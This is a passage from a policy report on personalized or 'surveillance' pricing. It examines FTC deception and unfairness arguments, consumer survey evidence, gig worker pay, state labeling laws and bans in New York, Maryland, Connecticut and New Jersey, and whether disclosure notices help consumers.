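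Groundwork Collaborative and the union are campaigning against the practice, and the name they use for it may affect the answers. Researchers running focus groups for the American Economic Liberties Project, another campaign group, found that the term "surveillance pricing" itself encouraged negative opinions. Opinions were more evenly split in a December 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, with 37 percent calling personalized prices less fair and 30 percent more fair (Talker Research's *Surveillance pricing*).

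About two-thirds of respondents to the same survey said they would stop shopping at a store that used their data to charge them more. This result bears more directly on the law, because a fact only has to be likely to affect customers' decisions to be material. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, and many would probably keep going to the nearest supermarket, but the result suggests that a notice would affect at least some customers' decisions.

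### Disliking a practice and expecting it

People can dislike a practice that they expect. In its April survey, Consumer Reports told respondents that many ride-share services charge more when demand is high, then asked their opinion. Six percent would allow increases with no maximum, 32 percent would allow them up to a fixed limit, and 41 percent said companies should have to keep prices consistent regardless of demand. The rest were unsure. Surge pricing is well known, so many of those who want to end it presumably already expect it. Likewise, many of the 78 percent in the Ipsos poll who want one price for every buyer may doubt that they are getting one.

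Focus groups offer some evidence about what people expect. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes three online sessions held in April 2026 with people from politically competitive congressional districts. One was for women over 50, one for men over 50, and one for younger adults of both sexes. Some participants knew that prices for flights, hotels and rides change with demand, but almost none had heard of prices based on personal data. Once the subject came up, though, most assumed that companies were already setting prices this way.

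Both findings matter to the FTC's case. Shoppers who had never heard of personalized pricing probably took a listed price to be the same for everyone. But a store that says nothing doesn't mislead shoppers if they already assume that stores adjust prices to each customer. These participants voiced their suspicions after a moderator raised the subject, however, and someone ordering milk on a phone may not think about it. Even a suspicious shopper doesn't know whether the price of a given carton is personalized. Three focus groups also can't measure how common either belief is.

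Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If 40 percent of grocery shoppers believed that everyone saw the same price, the agency could have a case even if the other 60 percent suspected otherwise.

Researchers could measure consumers' expectations directly with a survey. Before mentioning personal data, they could show people an ordinary app screen offering a carton of milk, a ride or a flight, and ask whether a neighbor ordering the same thing at the same moment would see the same price. To test materiality, they could then show a new group the same screen, add a notice about personalized pricing for a random half, and let everyone choose between buying and checking another seller. If 30 percent checked elsewhere without the notice and 50 percent did so with it, the notice would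 have changed the decision of about one person in five.

### Groceries, rides and air fares

Baker McKenzie notes that the FTC's theory is strongest where custom leads people to expect that similar shoppers will see the same price at the same time and place. Grocery stores are the clearest example among the businesses the FTC is studying. But grocery shoppers are also used to coupons and loyalty offers that other people don't get, so they may expect everyone to see the same shelf price but not to pay the same amount at checkout.

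Expectations about rides are less clear. Riders expect fares to change with demand, and the FTC does not object to that. Some younger focus group participants also suspected Uber of tracking people's habits to charge more for trips they needed to take. Uber's silence about such a practice would be less likely to mislead riders who already believe it happens, though they could be wrong about how Uber sets its fares.

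Airline passengers are probably the least likely to expect one price. Several of the older participants said they had seen different prices for flights and hotels than their spouses had. In an April 2026 letter, the National Consumers League (2026) and other advocates described a JetBlue representative's reply to a customer who had complained that a ticket to a funeral had gone up by $230. The representative advised the customer to try "clearing your cache and cookies or booking with an incognito window". JetBlue deleted the reply and said the representative had made a mistake. A fare can jump for other reasons, such as the last cheap seat selling, so the exchange isn't evidence that JetBlue used the customer's data. But passengers who read about it may come to expect airlines to use theirs.

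One weakness of the deception argument is that it depends on customs that companies can change. If grocery chains personalized prices for several years and news coverage made this common knowledge, fewer shoppers would expect a single price, and a chain that didn't disclose its personalized pricing would mislead fewer of them. This would weaken the unfairness argument less, because someone can know that stores personalize prices and still have no way to tell that she is paying an extra 60 cents for milk, or why.

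### Gig workers as consumers

The proposed policy statement covers the prices customers pay, not the pay companies offer gig workers. Section 5 is not limited to sales, but the deception test depends on what a reasonable consumer would think, and the unfairness test requires an injury to consumers. To use either test against personalized pay, the FTC has to treat the worker as a consumer.

The FTC took the position that gig workers are consumers in a 2022 policy statement on gig work. "No matter how gig companies choose to classify them, gig workers are consumers," Samuel Levine, then the head of consumer protection, said in the FTC's announcement. A ride-share driver fits the term fairly well, because she is in effect buying a service from the app, which finds her passengers and keeps part of what they pay. The argument would be harder to make for an ordinary employee whose boss sets her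 wages with payroll software. The statement also listed problems the FTC planned to pursue, including deception about pay and hours, unfair contract terms, and agreements between gig companies to fix wages.

The FTC does not seem to have withdrawn the 2022 statement, although the commissioners who adopted it have left. In January 2025, Ferguson voted against a different statement on gig workers, which the FTC adopted 3-2 (FTC, 2025). That statement addressed whether independent contractors can organize without breaking antitrust law, so his vote did not reject the view that gig workers are consumers. The October 2026 orders suggest that, under Ferguson, the agency still considers gig workers' pay part of its job. Withdrawing the 2022 statement would not remove the FTC's authority, which comes from Section 5.

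The FTC used Section 5 to protect gig workers both before and after 2022, mostly over misleading claims about earnings:

- In 2017, Uber agreed to pay $20 million. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Uber had advertised a median income of more than $90,000 a year for drivers in New York, when the real figure was about $61,000.
- In 2021, Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million over its Flex delivery service. The FTC alleged that Amazon had promised drivers all of their tips but secretly used some of the tip money to cover the base pay it had promised them.
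- In 2024, Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million. The FTC alleged that Lyft had advertised hourly earnings based on what the top fifth of its drivers made.

Amazon's case is the closest to the current inquiry because the FTC said the company had used data on average tips in each area to decide how much of its own money to contribute. If Amazon promised $18 an hour plus tips, and drivers in one area averaged $6 an hour in tips, it could pay $12 itself, cover the other $6 with tips, and leave drivers thinking they had earned $18 before tips. That calculation used data about an area rather than one driver, and the FTC objected to the broken promise. All three companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on whether personalized pay is legal.

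A false statement about how an app sets pay would fit these precedents. Instacart says it bases shoppers' pay only on features of the job. If the company's records showed that it also used each shopper's history of accepting offers, the FTC could call that statement deceptive.

If a company says nothing about how it sets pay, the FTC would need evidence of what workers expect, but the surveys above asked the general public about prices. A driver who remembers Uber's published rates might assume that everyone nearby gets the same offer, while someone who started last month might not. The FTC could more easily show that information about how pay is set matters to drivers. As Kala's model shows, a driver who knows that accepting a low offer will lead to more low offers has a reason to refuse it.

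Under the unfairness test, the injury could be large. If a driver gets $12 for trips that would pay another driver $14, and she makes 40 such trips a week for 50 weeks, she earns $4,000 less in a year. The company could reply that she saw each $12 offer and could have turned it down. The FTC would presumably answer, as it would for prices, that she could see the amount but not that her own history had lowered it. A court would also have to consider whether lower pay leads to lower fares for riders or more trips for other drivers.

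### The limit on airlines

The FTC can't apply these tests to the fares of Delta, United and JetBlue because Section 5 excludes air carriers. A separate law lets the Department of Transportation (DOT) stop unfair and deceptive practices by airlines, and DOT's regulations define those terms much as the FTC does. The National Consumers League therefore asked DOT to investigate airline pricing after the JetBlue incident (National Consumers League's *NCL Urges DOT Investigate Airline Pricing*).

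The FTC can still require the three airlines to answer its questions, because Section 6(b) has a different list of exempt businesses that does not include air carriers. If the answers showed that an airline had secretly raised fares for people traveling to funerals, the FTC could pass the evidence to DOT or describe the practice in its study, but it could not bring a Section 5 case itself.

None of the seven examples in the proposed policy statement involves an airline. The closest example is a hotel that charges a guest more because her data suggests she is traveling to a funeral. The FTC could take action against the hotel. It could probably also act against a travel website that used the same data to raise the price of her flight, because the exclusion covers airlines but not everyone who sells their tickets.

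## State laws, proposed bans and the dispute over disclosure

The FTC says it can't ban personalized pricing in all circumstances, but state legislatures can go further. By late August 2026, four states had enacted laws on the subject. New York requires sellers to label personalized prices, while Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey prohibit some of them.

### New York's label

Since 10 November 2025, sellers in New York have had to put a notice next to any price that an algorithm sets using the customer's personal data: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The seller doesn't have to say which data it used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. The law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific person or device (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A*, 2025).

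This definition covers much more than estimates of willingness to pay. Suppose a grocery app charges $3 to deliver to a home one mile from the store and $6 to a home five miles away. The app needs the customer's address to calculate the fee, so the fee may need a label even though the customer's neighbors pay the same amount.

The law exempts taxi and ride-share fares, but only if the company uses location data "solely" to calculate the fare from mileage and duration. The exemption may not apply if a ride-share company also uses the rider's location to add a storm surcharge.

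The law firm Proskauer reports in *Your Data, Your Price* that the label has appeared in food delivery apps. That shows some compliance, but a labeled price isn't necessarily personalized in the strict sense. A delivery company could truthfully display the label and still deny that it estimates how much each customer would pay.

The law exempts insurers, many financial companies, and prices offered to subscribers that are lower than the price guaranteed in their contract. It has no general exemption for loyalty programs.

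The state attorney general must first send a company a letter describing the violation and setting a deadline to fix it, and a company that adds the label by then owes no fine under this law. If the company misses the deadline, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction without proving that anyone lost money, and the court can impose a fine of up to $1,000 per violation.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the notice as a violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses say things. New York held off enforcing the law during the case. A federal court upheld the law, ruling that the notice was "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*. The ruling was about free speech, so it did not settle whether the notice helps anyone.

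When the law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James asked New Yorkers to report companies that left out the label, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shoppers to save screenshots of differing prices or missing labels. But complaints may be a poor way to find violations, because a shopper who sees no label can't tell whether the law required one. Differing prices may not indicate a violation either, since the Instacart and ride-share tests showed that two people can see different prices for reasons unrelated to their data.

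### Maryland's ban on higher food prices

The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), which took effect on 1 October 2026, was the first state ban on personalized pricing. It bars stores of at least 15,000 square feet that sell groceries, and services that deliver groceries, from using personal data to set a higher price for one customer or a group of customers. The act confusingly calls this practice "dynamic pricing".

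The ban covers only food that is exempt from sales tax, which includes most groceries but not meals for immediate consumption. A large supermarket therefore can't charge parents more for milk because they have children, but the act doesn't stop it from charging them more for detergent. Most restaurant orders on DoorDash would also fall outside the ban.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), an official summary of the final bill, lists the exemptions. Sellers can still offer promotions, temporary discounts and loyalty prices, and they can charge different prices when costs or local supply and demand differ. They can also offer a price to someone who agrees to provide personal data in return. If accepting an app's terms counts as agreement, that exemption could cover most online orders.

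The exemption for promotions leaves a simple way around the ban. In the earlier milk example, a chain charged families with children $4.60 and childless households $3.80. Using data to raise the families' price above the usual $4.00 would be illegal in Maryland. But the chain could probably charge the same prices legally by listing milk at $4.60 for everyone and sending childless households an 80-cent coupon.

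Sellers can't use data about race, religion or other legally protected characteristics to deny a customer an advantage that others receive. This rule covers any consumer product or service, so it should also apply to detergent coupons.

Only the state can enforce the act, with fines of up to $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for repeating it. The state must first send the seller a notice and allow 45 days to fix the problem, and it can't act if the seller does. If the milk chain overcharged 100,000 families, it would collect about $3.1 million in six months. If it then received a notice and stopped within 45 days, it would owe no fine. It could also keep the money, unless fixing the violation includes paying refunds.

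The attorney general's office said it would need a lawyer and a technologist to enforce the ban, costing about $325,000 a year. The legislature's analysts did not assume it would get them. They expected the office to pay at least for some outside training and technical help, and to ask for more staff if it received many complaints.

It is too early to judge the ban's effects. A company that received a notice on the first day had until mid-November to comply. Measuring the effect on prices would also require knowing how many stores personalized prices before the ban. Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* says it is unclear how widely grocery stores had adopted even dynamic pricing.

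### Wider bans in Connecticut and New Jersey

Connecticut's ban covers retailers of all kinds, as well as services that deliver for food businesses. Other companies can personalize prices, but if they use personal data to charge more online, they must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED BY A PRICE SETTING DEVICE USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Unlike New York's label, this notice tells customers that their data was used to raise the price.

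Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026), a seller outside the ban doesn't have to give the notice if it uses the data only to offer a discount. To count as a discount, the price must be "verifiably lower" than a genuine market price that is public and generally available. Ride-share companies could have trouble proving that a personalized fare meets this test. Uber, for example, maintains that its fares have no baseline.

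New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act covers only groceries, but it is the first of these laws to let consumers sue, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Violations can bring fines of up to $20,000, News From The States reports.

| State | Main rule | Who must follow it | Who can enforce it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Label personalized prices | Most sellers | Attorney general | 10 November 2025 |
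| Maryland | No higher personalized prices for groceries | Large food stores and grocery delivery services | Attorney general | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | No personalized prices, with exceptions for discounts | Retailers and food delivery services | Attorney general | 1 October 2026 in the act |
| New Jersey | No personalized prices for groceries | Businesses selling groceries | Attorney general and consumers | 1 August 2027 |

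The start date of Connecticut's ban is uncertain. *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), from ICSC, a trade group for shopping centers, says the ban begins on 1 July 2027. It also cites a second Connecticut bill, which may have changed the date.

New Jersey also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them. The pause starts on 1 February 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026). The State of New Jersey says the food workers' union UFCW supported the pause as a way to protect shoppers and workers.

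State laws probably won't affect air fares much. The federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, so Delta, United and JetBlue would have a strong defense against a state ban.

### New York's proposed ban

New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to replace the label with a ban, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. Governor Kathy Hochul does not seem to have signed or vetoed the bill as of early December. It would cover most industries, including ride-sharing, and take effect 180 days after becoming law. Companies would face penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one, and would no longer get a warning letter first.

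The bill treats discounts more strictly than Maryland's act does. An amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), measures discounts from a "reference price", which a seller must have openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. Sellers could not use personal data to set that price. They could offer some customers a discount only on certain grounds, such as membership in a loyalty program or past purchases from the same seller. They would have to disclose the conditions and give the discount to everyone who met them.

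The FTC staff's hypothetical pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional customers but not to regular ones. Maryland's ban would not apply to this practice, because it covers food and exempts promotions. Under New York's bill, the pharmacy could base the discount on purchase history, but it would have to tell customers so and offer the code to everyone who qualified. It could not combine that history with browsing data from a broker to work out who needed a discount.

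A separate New York bill would restrict both personalized pricing and electronic shelf labels in grocery stores and pharmacies. The Senate passed it in 2026, but it stalled in the Assembly. Assemblywoman Michaelle Solages plans to try again, according to *New York grocery pricing bill faces renewed push after stalling in Assembly* (2026). In mid-November, the New York City Council approved its own ban. New York was the second city to do so, Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. In California, a broad bill, AB 2564, was still pending in late August, according to Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026).

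### Limits on the data itself

States can also restrict the data that personalized pricing depends on. Connecticut's 2026 act bans the sale of people's precise locations. It also sets up a system that will let residents ask many data brokers at once to delete their data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* says Connecticut is the second state to adopt such a system.

Deletion requests would not remove what a store has recorded about its own customers, because the broker rules exempt companies that have or had a contract with the person. Companies could therefore continue to personalize many prices. ZipRecruiter's experiment used only answers that employers gave the company directly, and a supermarket could use its loyalty records just as well if every broker deleted its files.

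Connecticut residents can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, including any inferences it has drawn. In principle, a shopper could use this right to find out her score for price sensitivity. But the company can refuse if answering would reveal a trade secret, and it might claim that a score it uses to set prices is one.

### Rules on gig workers' pay

The state pricing laws protect people as buyers. New York's law applies to people buying for personal, family or household use, and Connecticut's excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Neither would help a driver who is offered $12 instead of $14 because of her history.

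Colorado has gone further on pay with a 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-075, that requires ride-share companies to show drivers how much the rider paid for a trip and how much of that the driver received. In the earlier airport example, the rider paid $26 and the driver who usually accepts low offers received $12. Colorado's law would let her see that the company kept $14, but not that it would have offered another driver $15.50.

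The information is more useful over many trips. Suppose a driver completes 100 similar trips on each of two apps, and riders pay a total of $2,400 on each. If one app pays her $1,300 and the other pays her $1,450, she has a good reason to prefer the second, provided she waits about as long between trips on both. Drivers could also pool their receipts, as members of the Colorado drivers' union did with FairFare. But the receipts would not include the offers that drivers refused, which are the best evidence of personalized pay.

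Some lawmakers want to ban personalized pay itself. In July 2025, Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act in Congress. The bill would prohibit companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices or wages.

A New York bill presents limits on personalized pricing as a way to protect workers. The practice "will lead to the elimination of numerous jobs," according to the bill's text on the New York State Senate website. That claim is about the number of jobs. Restricting prices would not stop a company from paying two drivers differently for the same trip.

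### Prospects in Congress

Congress has held hearings and sent letters but has not passed a law on personalized pricing. On 4 August 2026, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Your Data, Their Profit: The Consumer Cost of AI Surveillance Pricing". In September, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, praised the FTC's draft and supported a final policy with a "clear, workable, and well-supported legal framework".

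Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bills from the current Congress will expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. A new law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A disclosure requirement probably has a better chance than a ban because it is close to what Comer and the Republican-led FTC already support. But it could weaken protection in states with stricter laws if Congress wrote it to override them.

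### Whether a notice is enough

Supporters of disclosure argue that people have a right to know how companies use their data, and can then decide for themselves. When New York's label took effect, James said that "New Yorkers deserve to know whether their personal information is being used" to set prices. The FTC objects to concealed prices on similar grounds.

How much a notice helps depends partly on whether checking another seller is worth the time. Buchholz and colleagues estimated that riders in Prague valued their time at an average of $13.21 an hour. The table uses that figure to compare the value of the time spent checking with hypothetical surcharges.

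| Purchase | Surcharge | Time to check another seller | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton of milk | $0.60 | 3 minutes | $0.66 |
| Ride across town | $3.00 | 1 minute | $0.22 |
| Week's groceries | $6.00 | 15 minutes | $3.30 |

A notice could easily benefit the person booking the ride, but the shopper buying milk would do better to ignore it. She might ignore it even if she bought milk every week and lost more than $30 a year.

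New York's label makes the choice harder because it doesn't show how much the fare was adjusted or whether it went up or down. If half the labeled rides cost $3 more than usual and half cost $3 less, checking the other app would still be worthwhile, but a rider who simply avoided labeled fares would miss a discount as often as she avoided a surcharge. If every fare in both apps carried the label, it wouldn't help her choose between them.

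GALA's *FTC Proposes Personalized Pricing Enforcement Policy* (2026) points out that the FTC's proposed notice would give customers more information than New York's label does, because it would explain the basis for the price. A customer who learned that a store had used her past purchases to set her price could sign out or shop elsewhere, but she still would not know what the store would have charged without the data. A notice that read "Standard price $4.00, your price $4.60" would give her more information in fewer words, as long as the store could not also personalize the standard price.

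In 2021, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a laboratory experiment that tested such notices on participants in Ireland and Chile. The notices did little to help people recognize personalized prices and had no significant effect on what they bought. Outside the laboratory, people spending their own money on familiar products might pay more attention, but they would also see the notices so often that they might stop reading them.

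Disclosure could work even if few customers read it. A store might give up personalized prices to avoid displaying a disclosure label, especially if its competitors had no label. Customers would benefit even if they never noticed the change, unless they had been getting the lower prices.

### The case for limits and bans

Critics of disclosure want the law to restrict what companies do with the data. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the FTC should limit harmful uses and give consumers "meaningful control" over how their information affects prices. The privacy group EPIC supports bans and argues in *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) that surveillance pricing "takes advantage of consumers at their most vulnerable".

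That argument is convincing when people can't act on a notice, like the rider with chest pains or a family with only one grocery store within reach.

But a ban is no easier for outsiders to enforce than a labeling requirement. A shopper who pays $4.60 for milk can't tell whether the store broke the law, and an attorney general has to obtain the store's records to find out. Consumer Reports wants Connecticut to let consumers sue, because the attorney general's resources are limited. A family that loses $62.40 a year is unlikely to sue alone, but lawyers could combine thousands of such claims and use the lawsuit to demand pricing records. They would still need some initial evidence that the store had used personal data.

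Consumer Reports also wants Connecticut to tighten its discount exemptions and make all of them depend on public terms. The act already requires retailers to post the terms of many discounts, but not of those meant to keep a customer from leaving a service. Shoppers could act on public terms, for example by joining a program after reading that new members get $5 off. A notice that an algorithm used their data leaves them to guess what to change.

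A ban also takes away prices that benefit some people, such as the $3.80 milk price for childless households. The ZipRecruiter results suggest that even a well-meant limit on data can leave customers as a group worse off.

### Discounts and loyalty programs

Retailers warn that the new rules would threaten popular discounts. According to Faegre Drinker, the National Retail Federation and two other trade groups argued in response to the FTC's draft that retailers do not use personal data to raise prices, and that broad disclosure rules would discourage legitimate loyalty programs. In New Jersey, the National Grocers Association asked the governor for "targeted" changes before she signed the ban, Grocery Dive reports.

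The warning doesn't apply well to the state bans. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all allow loyalty prices, although Connecticut requires retailers to post the terms. A law like Maryland's would also cost retailers little if they never use personal data to raise prices.

The objection is stronger against labels. Under New York's law, a shopper who gets $2 off detergent because of her purchase history may see the same notice as one who pays $2 extra. She might distrust a genuine discount, and the store might decide that the offer isn't worth the suspicion. Faegre Drinker notes that the FTC's draft also doesn't clearly distinguish a loyalty discount from a personalized increase.

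Losing a personal discount would not necessarily hurt customers as a group. Suppose a store lists detergent at $12 and sends a $2 coupon to half its customers. If a new rule led it to drop the coupon and charge everyone $11, the coupon holders would pay $1 more and the other half would pay $1 less. The main losers would be people who buy at $10 but not at $11, and the retailers' case depends on how many such people there are.

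Requiring public terms could also make some discounts less generous. If the pharmacy announced $3 off for anyone who had bought nothing for 60 days, some regular customers would delay purchases or open a second account. The pharmacy might respond by cutting the discount to $1. This is a drawback of disclosure, though it arises because regular customers have learned something useful.

### A notice that drivers could use

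Drivers have less time to act on a notice than shoppers do. A driver has 15 to 30 seconds to accept a trip, often while driving, and can't look into why an offer is low in that time. She would not learn what another driver would get even from a clear message, such as "We based this offer on trips you accepted before."

A weekly statement would give her time to think. It could show that the app had used her history to adjust 60 of her 200 offers, lowering them by an average of $1.50 from its standard offer for the same trips. She could then refuse more low offers, as Kala's model suggests, or spend more time on another app. If she could not afford to turn down work, she would see how much the lower offers were costing her, but only a limit on personalized pay would prevent the loss.
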